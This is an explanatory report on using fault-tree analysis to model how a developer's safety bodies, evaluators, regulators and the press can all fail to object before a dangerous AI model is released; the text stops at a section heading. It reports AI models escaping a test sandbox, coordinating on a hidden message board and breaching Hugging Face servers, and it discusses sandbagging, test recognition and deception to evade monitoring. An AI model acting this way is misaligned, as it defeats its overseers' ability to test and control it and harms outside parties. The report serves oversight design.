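# Fault-tree modeling of AI oversight

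## What is a fault tree, and what would one of AI oversight show?

Fault tree analysis is a method from safety engineering for working out how a system could fail in one particular way. An analyst writes down the failure, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until the remaining faults are too simple or too poorly understood to break down further. The resulting diagram is a tree with the failure at the top and its possible origins at the ends of the branches. Engineers have drawn such trees for missiles, aircraft and nuclear power plants since the 1960s.

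The faults in a tree can be human errors as well as broken parts, so the method can take in organisations too. The system of interest here is the group of bodies that could detect a dangerous AI model and object before its developer releases it. Each such body is an overseer, or channel. There are five kinds:

- the developer's own safety bodies
- outside evaluators
- government institutes
- regulators
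- the press and independent researchers

A fault tree is a way to find out how much protection each overseer adds when several watch the same model. A household example shows how the added protection can be less than expected.

### Two smoke alarms and one battery

Suppose a house has two smoke alarms, one in the hall and one in the bedroom, and an electrician has wired both to a single battery pack. The failure to explain is that a fire burns and neither alarm sounds. In the vocabulary of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the standard manual on the subject, this one undesired outcome is the top event. The tree beneath it looks like this:

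```
A fire burns and neither alarm sounds           (top event)
  INHIBIT gate, condition: there is a fire
    Neither alarm is able to sound
      AND gate
        Hall alarm is silent
          OR gate
            hall sensor is broken
            battery is flat
        Bedroom alarm is silent
          OR gate
            bedroom sensor is broken
            battery is flat
            closed door keeps the smoke out     (undeveloped)
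```

The tree is easiest to read from the bottom. An OR gate joins the faults under each alarm, and its output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. The hall alarm is silent if its sensor is broken, its battery is flat, or both. Each input to an OR gate is the output with a cause attached, such as "silent because the battery is flat".

An AND gate joins the two alarms, and its output occurs only if all of its inputs occur. The gate above it is an INHIBIT gate, a special case of the AND gate in which a single fault leads to the output only while a stated condition holds. Here, the failure of both alarms leads to the output only if the house is on fire. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a petrol line, which cold weather freezes only if the temperature drops below the fuel's freezing point.

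The broken sensors and the flat battery are basic events, meaning that the analyst does not break them down any further. The analyst chooses where to stop, and a battery manufacturer might instead take "battery is flat" as a top event and analyze its causes. The closed door is an undeveloped event. It may have causes worth knowing, but the analyst either has no information about how this household treats its doors or thinks the matter too minor to pursue. Fault tree diagrams mark basic events with a circle and undeveloped events with a diamond.

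The most useful thing to read off a finished tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of events at the bottom of the tree that together cause the top event, none of which can be left out. Given a fire, the house has three of them:

- the battery is flat
- both sensors are broken
- the hall sensor is broken and the bedroom door is closed

A flat battery and a broken hall sensor would also leave the house silent, but that pair is not minimal because the flat battery is enough on its own. The flat battery is a shared event, a basic event that appears under more than one detector, so it silences several detectors at once.

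### Why redundancy is an AND gate

Engineers call the second alarm redundancy. A fault tree represents redundancy with an AND gate, because a fire goes unannounced only if every alarm fails. Multiplying the alarms' failure probabilities can understate the risk if the failures are not independent.

Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken on the night of the fire, each battery has a 1 in 100 chance of being flat, these faults are independent, and the bedroom door is open. One alarm would then be silent with probability 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, about 1 time in 50. Two alarms with separate batteries would both be silent with probability 0.0199 × 0.0199, about 1 time in 2,500. Two alarms sharing a battery would both be silent with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, about 1 time in 99. Although both houses have two alarms under an AND gate, adding a second alarm cuts the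 risk about fiftyfold if it has its own battery and roughly halves it if it shares the old one.

Vesely and colleagues do a similar calculation for two amplifiers in parallel. If each fails 1 time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the pair fails 1 time in a million. They then account for the fact that a short circuit in either amplifier brings down the pair. Counting the less well understood kinds of failure as equally serious, they get a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times higher. They point out that the AND gate "implies nothing whatsoever about the antecedents of the input faults", so finding out whether the detectors might fail for a common reason requires looking further down the branches.

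### From missiles to reactors

Bell Laboratories introduced fault-tree analysis in 1962 to assess the launch control system of the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, and Boeing began using it for civil aircraft in 1966 (*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, 2022). Despite the missile's complexity, the Minuteman analysis that Vesely and colleagues describe needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a launch caused by a fault. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986 because an early calculation had given such a low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, published its Reactor Safety Study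 in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider it the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. (They also credit the nuclear industry with developing the method, but the missile work came first.) From 1975 the commission ran a course on fault trees for its staff and contractors, and in January 1981 it published the course textbook, the *Fault Tree Handbook*.

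### Two cautions from the Handbook

Vesely and colleagues insist that a fault tree is a qualitative model. People often add numbers to it later, but the tree is complete without them. In the house example, the battery was a single point of failure before anyone assumed a probability for it. The Reactor Safety Study could give typical failure rates for active components such as relays and pumps (above 1 in 10,000 for each time they have to work). No comparable table seems to exist for safety boards or government institutes, so the structure of an AI oversight tree may be the only part anyone can defend.

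They also warn that a tree doesn't model everything that could go wrong. It covers one top event and only the faults under it that the analyst finds credible. The smoke-alarm tree leaves out a decorator who tapes over both alarms and forgets about them, though that would keep the alarms from sounding as surely as a flat battery would.

Redundancy makes such omissions worse, as an example in the *Handbook* shows. An analyst considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more, then adds a backup for each, which reduces the calculated risk to around 1 in a million. The events left out of the analysis, at around 1 in 10,000, are now the most likely cause of failure, so the analyst believes the system is a hundred times safer than it is. When a "naive reliability calculator" produces a figure like 10⁻¹⁶, Vesely and colleagues take it to mean that the system will fail in some way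 nobody considered, and with a much higher probability.

### Earlier trees of management and of AI risk

In the early 1970s, W. G. Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, extended fault trees to management with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), which he devised in a study for the predecessor of the US Department of Energy. *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992) dates the first version to 1971 and the second, which followed two years of trials at a reactor testing station in Idaho, to 1973. The diagram has more than 1,500 basic events. The losses from an accident are at the top, with two branches below. One covers "assumed risks", which the proper level of management had analysed and accepted, and the other covers oversights and omissions. An AND gate divides the second branch into the specific controls that failed and the management system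 behind them, because MORT's users had found that accidents involve both. An investigator colours deficient boxes red, adequate ones green, and those that still lack evidence blue.

The "oversight" in MORT's name means something that somebody overlooked, rather than supervision. MORT shows that fault tree logic can handle plans that nobody rehearsed and warnings that never reached the right person, although Knox and Eicher concede that judging such things "less than adequate" is partly subjective. But MORT compares one enterprise's safety programme with an ideal one. AI oversight involves separate organisations, and the interesting failures may lie in what they have in common.

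The best-known fault tree about AI has a much larger top event. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself far beyond human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

- such a takeoff is possible
- somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts it
- containment fails
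- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the parameters too uncertain. In two places they also cannot tell which gate is right, so they mark the gate "AND/OR?", which is a clear and perhaps underused way to show uncertainty.

Barrett and Baum's model does include overseers, as review boards that could steer or stop risky research. The boards are drawn as interventions, with arrows to the events they might make less likely. In the accompanying text, Barrett and Baum list several ways a board could fall short: it could misjudge how risky a project is, lack authority over research in other countries, or never hear of a secret project. Their tree includes none of these failures as events, whereas a fault tree of oversight would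 start from failures like these.

Fault trees are still rarely used to study AI risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, cites only Barrett and Baum for the use of fault trees on the superintelligence scenario. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* recommends that development teams use them to trace how small ethical failures inside an AI system add up to a large one, but warns that the trees become complex for large systems and can barely represent time.

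Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more sceptical of fault trees. They adapt to AI the wider discipline of probabilistic risk assessment, which includes fault trees and estimates how likely and how severe various harms would be. They ask assessors for rough bands instead of exact probabilities. They argue that a fault tree of component failures can be insufficient for an AI system. A neural network is harder to divide into components than a power grid, where an engineer can combine the failure rates of generators, lines and breakers. The AI system may also fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram.

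That objection seems right for a fault tree of the AI system's internals, but weaker for a tree of the people examining it. A safety board or a regulator can be divided into identifiable parts, such as who sits on it, what it gets to see, and when it has to decide. The objection still applies in part, because these people are examining an AI system that could behave in ways that defeat them.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that the field has no consensus on whether a fault tree or another kind of model suits a given AI risk. They also report that most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, which they think is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to forty-five in a model with ten. The problem bears directly on redundancy, because wrongly assuming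 independence is the most damaging error in a tree built around an AND gate. Jackson and colleagues still see value in building a model before anyone can quantify it, because the work makes assumptions explicit and exposes gaps in the evidence.

### The shape of an oversight tree

Nobody appears to have published a fault tree of the oversight system itself, in which each body's failure to object is a separate branch. The literature is scattered, though, so one could exist under another name. The tree in the following sections was therefore built for this report, and every probability in it is an assumption, labelled as such.

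A fault tree of AI oversight resembles the one for the house with two alarms. The top event is, roughly, that a dangerous model is released and no overseer has objected. An INHIBIT gate adds the condition that the model is dangerous, since failing to object to a harmless model is not a failure of oversight. Below it, an AND gate requires every overseer to fail to object. Under each overseer, an OR gate collects the possible reasons, such as having no access to the model or running tests that miss the danger.

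Five overseers under the AND gate require five separate failures only if no event at the bottom of the tree affects more than one of them. If the developer's safety board, an outside evaluator and a government institute all rely on the developer's description of the model, and that description is wrong, one error makes all three fail, much as the flat battery silenced two alarms. Something similar could happen without any human error. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were worried about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass tests from any number of examiners.

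A tree can show events like these before anyone knows how likely they are. It can also show which overseers add a real obstacle and which only repeat another's work. But the AND gate is correct only if the failure being modeled is that every overseer stayed silent. If one overseer objects and the developer releases the model anyway, the release doesn't count as a failure in this tree.

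## How should the failure at the top of the tree be defined?

Two analysts could start from an obvious wording of the top event, "a dangerous model is deployed without any overseer objecting", and draw quite different trees. One might count a model as deployed once the developer's own staff are using it, while the other might count it only after the public launch.

Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because one that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. One suitable top event they list is the crash of a commercial airliner with the loss of several hundred lives. For AI oversight, "AI causes a disaster" would be too general, because the tree would have to cover everything that could go wrong before and after release. "The developer's safety board misreads a biology test" would be too specific,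 because it leaves out every other overseer.

They also have a rule that the wording must state precisely what the fault is and when it occurs, as in "motor fails to start when power is applied". If the statement doesn't fit in its box on the diagram, the analyst should draw a bigger box. The wording above breaks this rule because it doesn't specify what makes a model dangerous, what counts as deployment, whose objection matters or how early the objection has to come.

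One argument for modeling failure rather than success is that people find failure easier to agree on. They may disagree about whether a new aircraft is a success if it flies fast but carries less than its designers hoped, but they will agree that it has failed if it crashes. Unlike a crash, the release of a dangerous AI model may look ordinary on the day, and people could still disagree a year later about whether it was a failure.

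### What counts as dangerous

The largest developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in areas such as hacking or biology that call for extra precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model reaches this level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed there.

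A threshold like this has the advantage that people can test for it before release. But it measures what a model can do, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whom they target and how. Jackson and colleagues similarly prefer to assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release, but their quality would make no difference to the tree if crossing the threshold were enough to make a model dangerous.

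A developer can also move its own threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. A revision could well make the rules stricter, but if the framework defined danger, it could also reclassify a model as dangerous or safe when the model itself had not changed. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object that prominent AI companies have largely set these thresholds themselves, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set them. Thresholds also come in tiers, so an analyst would have to choose which tier counts as the failure. For example, Newman and colleagues cite Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning" threshold and that later versions might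 reach the critical one.

A worse mistake would be to call a model dangerous only once its developer has designated it dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI gathered more evidence and made the designation by 1 September. If the extra tests had wrongly come back negative, Astra would have counted as safe under this definition. The tree would therefore leave out some of the failures it is meant to find, because a dangerous model that its developer missed would not count as dangerous.

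California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI enacted in September 2025, draws the line by the size of the harm instead. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

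- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's law excludes some risks, such as those from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. New York now uses the same definition, because lawmakers amended the state's RAISE Act to replace an earlier term with California's (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

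A developer cannot rewrite a statutory definition, and because this one concerns risk, a model can meet it before anyone is hurt. But the requirement that the risk be foreseeable suits a law better than a fault tree, because a danger that no available test could have revealed might not count. A tree built on this definition could leave out the case in which every overseer fails because none could have known of the danger.

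The single-incident requirement also excludes a lot of harm. If criminals used a model to steal $10 million from each of 200 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would probably be its own incident. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely supervises seems to fall outside the list of behaviors. Any such list is risky for a new technology because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can clearly specify how their systems might fail, but nobody can do so for frontier AI.

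Waiting to see whether harm occurs would settle many of these arguments. SB 53 has a second category, the "critical safety incident", that mostly works this way, since three of its four kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

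Judging an overseer in hindsight is unreliable because outcomes depend partly on luck. Vesely and colleagues distinguish between a good decision and a correct one, using the example of someone who buys 1,000 shares. If the price has plummeted six months later, the decision was bad, but it could still have been correct given what the buyer knew. Similarly, a dangerous model could do no harm because nobody who wanted to misuse it tried to, but an overseer that let it through would still have missed the danger.

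The tree therefore borrows the scale of harm from SB 53 and drops most of the rest. A model counts as dangerous if releasing it as planned, with the planned safeguards and users, would carry a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk qualifies even if nobody could have foreseen it, and even if the harm never happens.

This definition has two weaknesses. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for a material risk, so anyone who wants to count dangerous models will have to choose one. Nobody can directly observe whether a model meets the definition, so it will be hard to measure how often overseers miss a dangerous model.

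### Why danger is a condition

The model being dangerous is the condition on the INHIBIT gate, like the fire in the smoke-alarm tree, because overseers do not make a model dangerous. This tree takes that condition as given and covers what happens next. Explaining how the model became dangerous would need a separate tree covering training and safeguards.

The probability that an overseer fails to object therefore has to be the probability given that the model is dangerous. This is easy to get wrong, because most of what people see of an overseer is how it behaves with models that are not dangerous. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that an evaluator objects to one of those five and to none of the other 95. It is right about 96 of the 100 models, but an evaluator that never objected would be right about only one fewer. Because it missed four of the five dangerous models,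 its miss probability is 80%.

The 80% belongs under the AND gate, and the condition that the model is dangerous enters separately, as the 5%. If this evaluator were the only overseer and the developer released every model it did not object to, the top event would occur for 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of all models, or 4 in 100. Keeping the two numbers separate also lets people disagree about one and still accept the other. For example, someone who thinks dangerous models are ten times rarer can still accept the 80%.

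An event may need to be conditioned on an earlier failure as well as on the model being dangerous. Vesely and colleagues advise that when one failure affects another, the analyst should include this in the event's description, as "B occurs given the occurrence of A". For example, an outside evaluator may see a model only after the developer's safety board has approved it. Any dangerous models the evaluator sees are then ones the board failed to catch, and these may well be the hardest to recognize. An evaluator that catches most dangerous models in a trial could do much worse with these.

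### What counts as deployment

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outsider mainly for evaluation or development does not count. This boundary is convenient for the tree because an outside evaluator can examine a model before it is deployed. It also sets a definite deadline for objections, when the first outside customer gets access.

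But many releases happen in stages. A model might be safe when only ten carefully chosen security firms can use it, but dangerous once anyone can sign up. Vesely and colleagues note that a system can have boundaries in time as well as in space, and that the analyst should review its physical boundaries after each change of phase. The simplest way to apply this is to treat each widening of access as a new release. The overseers then get another chance to object, and the analyst has to reassess whether the model is dangerous given the new set of planned users.

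Internal use is harder to deal with. SB 53's definition of deployment excludes it, but other parts of the law address it. New York's law is broader and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A tree about public release leaves out internal use, and an incident in July 2026 showed how much that can matter.

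OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls, reached the internet and used an improvised message board to share what they had found. They searched outside services for solutions to the test. On 11 and 12 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

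Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the next day the company's investigators connected it to Hugging Face.

The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said was "never intended for public release". The top event did not occur, because OpenAI had not planned a release that anyone could object to, but an outside company still suffered an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part. It was running with weaker safeguards than the public version has, so its behavior in the test does not show whether releasing it was dangerous.

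An analyst could widen "release" to include internal tests and internal use. That would put the Hugging Face incident in the tree, but the AND gate would fit many internal models poorly. Journalists, regulators and outside evaluators can't object to an experiment they have never heard of, so the only working overseers for those models would be the developer's own. A separate tree seems better. Its top event might be "a model under internal test or in internal use harms an outsider, and nobody stops it in time". For the loss of a submerged submarine, Vesely and colleagues similarly suggest separating failure under attack from failure in routine operation.

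OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The tree here covers only the move to external deployment. If developers keep their most capable models in-house for longer, the tree will cover a smaller share of the risk.

### Whose objection counts

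The word "any" in the original wording causes the most trouble. In June 2025, Newman and colleagues argued that society must learn to say no to future AI releases because models had begun to approach established risk thresholds. If their article counted as an objection to every later model, every later release would have an objector, so the top event could not occur, no matter how bad the model was or how little anyone had examined it.

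The same thing happens without a standing objection if the crowd is large enough. Assume that 1,000 commentators each have a 1% chance of objecting to any given release, independently of one another and of whether the model is dangerous. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. On paper that is excellent protection, but the commentators cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and at least one of them would object to almost every safe release too.

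The analyst has to list the overseers by name before the model's release, and include only those that could learn something about that model in time. The list could include a newspaper whose reporters are investigating the model, but not "the press" in general. It could also include Newman and colleagues if they examined the model before release. A body that objects to every model can meet this test even though its objections give no information about any specific model, so the analyst should also check whether it ever lets a model pass.

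In this tree, an objection is a recorded statement by a listed overseer that the model should not be released as planned. The overseer must make it before the release, to someone able to stop the release.

**Recorded.** Without a record, an overseer can claim after an accident that it had voiced doubts, and nobody can check.

**Before release.** Vesely and colleagues describe a Civil War general, Beauregard, who sent a message and then two amended versions, each by a different mounted messenger. All three arrived, but in the wrong order, which affected the battle badly. This was a fault even though no messenger had failed. An evaluator whose accurate warning arrives a week after release is much like those messengers.

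**To someone able to stop it.** Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realize that the board existed, so the team's discovery made no difference. A published objection can meet this part of the definition if it concerns the model in question and appears while the developer can still act on it.

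**Should not be released as planned.** Expressing concern does not count as objecting to the release. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, its published account of the model's tests and risks. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" along many dimensions but judged that this did not amount to a major new risk, and it released the model with additional security measures. An overseer that asks for stricter safeguards has objected if the plan lacks them. If the developer then adds them, the overseer has a new plan to judge.

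Under this definition, an objection counts even if it doesn't identify the right danger. If a regulator opposes a release over privacy and the model turns out to be useful for making weapons, the objection still counts, even though nobody saw the real problem. A stricter analyst could require the objection to name the danger, but would then have to decide how closely a vague warning must match it.

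### Release without objection, and release not stopped

Even with every term defined, the top event excludes cases where an overseer objects but the developer goes ahead anyway. Whether this is a gap depends on what the analyst wants to know, so having two top events helps.

| | A: release without objection | B: release not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A developer releases a dangerous model and no listed overseer has objected | A developer releases a dangerous model, whether or not a listed overseer has objected |
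| Includes | Cases in which every overseer lacked access, missed the danger, ran out of time or kept quiet | Everything in A, plus cases in which the developer ignored or overruled an objection, or the objector had no power to block the release |
| Omits | Releases that went ahead over an objection, harm from internal use, and safe models that overseers wrongly blocked | Harm from internal use, and safe models that overseers wrongly blocked |
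| Question it answers | Would anyone notice the danger and speak up? | Would anything keep the model from reaching users? |

A is B with the added requirement that nobody objected, so every case of A is also a case of B, and A cannot be more likely than B. The cases in B but not in A are the releases that went ahead despite an objection.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that developers plan to release 100 dangerous models. No overseer objects to 40 of them, and all 40 are released. An overseer objects to each of the other 60, which stops 45 of those releases but not the remaining 15. A has then occurred 40 times and B 55 times.

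Now suppose that better tests cut the number of models that escape any objection from 40 to 20, but the developers overrule all 20 of the new objections. A has fallen by half, but B is still 55, so the public is no safer even though the overseers have become much better at noticing danger.

A is the more useful top event for deciding which evaluators to fund or what access to give them, because it isolates the failure to detect and report a danger. B matters more to someone who has to live with the consequences of a release, because an objection that did not stop the release would not have protected anyone, even if it might help a court decide who was to blame.

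### Blocking a safe model

Neither top event covers the opposite mistake, in which overseers keep a safe and useful model from the public. Although this is also a failure of oversight, it needs its own tree rather than another branch, because a fault tree explains one failure at a time. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a doorbell, which may stay silent when a visitor presses the button, ring when nobody has pressed it, or keep ringing after the visitor lets go. Each of these is a separate top event, and a flat battery helps to explain only the silence.

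For a wrongly blocked model, the condition at the INHIBIT gate is that the model is safe. The basic events also change: an evaluator might run a test that exaggerates the danger or apply a threshold that is too strict, whereas in A the test misses the danger or the threshold is too lax. If every overseer has a veto, one mistaken objection is enough to block the release, so the overseers' errors combine at an OR gate instead of an AND gate. Each overseer added to catch dangerous models then adds another way a safe one could be blocked.

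## How can a developer's own safety bodies fail to object?

Each overseer has its own branch under the AND gate of top event A, and each branch starts with the fault that the overseer did not object before the release. A developer's safety team, review group, board committee and other employees can object earliest because they see a model before outsiders do. The branch for any one of them can serve as a pattern for the rest.

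### Six ways to stay silent

Vesely and colleagues build a branch by tracing a fault back one immediate cause at a time, instead of jumping to its root cause. In their example, subsystem A sends a signal to subsystems B and C, either of which can pass it to subsystem D, which sends it to its destination, E. They note that the subsystems could be valves, amplifiers, or part of a corporation's chain of command.

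If no signal reaches E, the immediate cause is "no output from D". This can happen either because D received nothing or because D received a signal and failed to pass it on. An analyst who writes "no input to D" as the cause leaves out every case in which D itself broke down.

A safety body's objection must reach someone able to stop the release in time. If that doesn't happen, one of six failures has occurred. The body may never have begun a review, or may have begun one without proper access to the right model. If it had the right model, its tests may have missed the danger. If the tests revealed the danger, the body may have misjudged the results. If it concluded that the model was too dangerous, it may have kept quiet or objected too late.

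The result is one OR gate with six basic events:

```
Overseer makes no timely objection to a dangerous model
  OR gate
    1  Nobody triggers a review
    2  The overseer lacks access or sees the wrong version
    3  Its tests do not reveal the danger
    4  It misreads the result or judges it below the threshold
    5  It does not voice the finding
    6  It voices the finding too late
```

Each event assumes the earlier steps went right. For example, "Its tests do not reveal the danger" means the overseer tested the right version and still found nothing. "Does not voice the finding" covers both complete silence and informal remarks, such as mentioning a worry to a colleague over lunch, which would not count as an objection.

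An OR gate makes reliability hard to achieve. If, for illustration, each of the six steps went wrong 10% of the time when the model is dangerous and the earlier steps have gone right, the overseer would object in time with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and fail to do so 47% of the time. Perfect tests would only lower that 47% to 41%, because the other five steps could still fail. Halving all six failure rates would lower it to 26%.

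### Faults that come from upstream

Vesely and colleagues also choose the gate by asking whether the fault can be a failure of the component itself. If it can, they tell the analyst to draw an OR gate and look for three kinds of cause, which they call primary, secondary and command faults.

A primary fault happens under conditions the component should be able to handle, such as when a defective weld makes a pressure tank burst below its rated pressure. A review group has a primary fault if it misreads an accurate report despite having plenty of time.

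A secondary fault happens under conditions beyond what the component was built for, as when the same tank bursts above its rated pressure. A group that can review one model a month might make mistakes if it had to review three in a week.

In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of an arming device in a warhead that closes too soon because of an erroneous signal from another device. A review group commits a command fault if it reasons correctly from a report about the wrong version of a model and recommends release. Someone reading the minutes might find nothing to criticize.

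Each kind of fault needs a different repair. New members might fix a primary fault, and a lighter workload might fix a secondary one. Neither would help with a command fault, because whoever wrote the report made the mistake. The group could guard against a command fault by asking for raw test results as well as the summary, though it would need people with the time and skill to read them.

### Why a leak does not count as protection

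Suppose a review group has wrongly cleared a model, and an engineer who knows about the mistake could break the company's confidentiality rules by sending the test results to a newspaper. An analyst might want to treat this possible leak as another safeguard.

Under the Handbook's "No Miracles" rule, the analyst can't count on a leak. If a component's normal functioning lets a fault continue, the analyst must assume that the component functions normally. Confidentiality rules normally keep results inside a company, so the analyst must assume they do so here. People do leak, so a tree without leaks may overstate the danger a little, but nobody can maintain or test a safeguard that depends on an employee breaking the rules at the right moment.

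The same rule requires the analyst to include any component that would stop the fault if it worked normally. If employees have an official way to report concerns to someone who can delay a release, that channel belongs in the tree, along with the ways it could fail.

### Where to stop

An analyst could keep dividing these events almost forever. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone, which an analyst could break down into screws, then molecules, then atoms. They suggest stopping when the analysis needs no more detail for its purpose or, if the aim is to calculate a probability, at failures for which data exist.

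Hardly any data exist on how often safety bodies fail, so the purpose of the fault tree has to determine how finely to divide each failure. It is sensible to stop when a further division would not change what anybody should do. "Does not voice the finding" is worth dividing into "fears dismissal" and "does not know whom to tell", because the first calls for job protection and the second for a name and a telephone number. "Fears dismissal" is not worth dividing by the size of each person's mortgage, because the remedy would be the same. However, an analyst should go deeper if two overseers might be silent for the same underlying reason.

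With that limit, the six events might take the following forms inside a developer. The examples are hypothetical.

| Event | Safety team | Review group | Board committee | Other employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Treats an update as too minor to test | Never hears of a launch that a product team calls an experiment | Does not find the release on its agenda | Do not know that a release is coming |
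| No access, or wrong version | Tests a version from before the last round of training | Receives a report on that earlier version | Receives a one-page summary | Can see only part of the results |
| Tests miss the danger | Uses tests that the model recognizes | Orders no further tests after a clean automated result | Asks no question that would expose the problem | Try the model only on everyday work |
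| Misjudgment | Treats a near miss as a pass | Decides that rival models are just as risky | Mistakes a split recommendation for a unanimous one | Assume that the experts must be right |
| Not voiced | Softens a warning into a "concern" | Keeps its doubts out of the recommendation | Prefers not to challenge the chief executive | Fear for their jobs |
| Too late | Finishes its last test after launch | Sends its advice after launch | Meets after launch | Find the right person to tell after launch |

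### The safety team

The safety team usually runs the tests that the other internal bodies rely on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires every model it covers to undergo automated tests before deployment. These tests measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and the results go into a Capabilities Report.

A review begins only if the framework covers the model or update. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, any significant change in how people can use an existing model, and smaller updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". For these smaller updates, someone has to notice the increase before the process for measuring capability starts. If the people who made a dangerous update neither expected nor saw anything unusual, it could miss its review without anyone breaking a rule.

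The safety team may also be testing a slightly different model from the one users will get. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, which may have to be a separate variant. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but later training could widen the difference between the tested model and the released one.

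A model might also perform worse in a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research and proposes either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European rules, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. That practice helps a great deal when tests are inconclusive, because doubt then leads to more caution, but it cannot help when a wrong result looks conclusive.

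Other developers promise less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). Nine of the policies set out when or how often to run evaluations, and seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. When a policy lacks these commitments, outsiders have less reason to rule out a missed review or a weak test, though the developer may still test well.

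How a safety team is organized can affect several of the six events. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

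TNW gives arguments for both a central safety team and specialists inside the product teams. A central team sees the whole picture, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Specialists inside the product teams do the analysis closer to the engineering, and their warnings are less likely to go unread. On this branch of the fault tree, the specialists should have better access to the right version, but they might find it harder to object to their own team's launch. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

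### The review group that advises management

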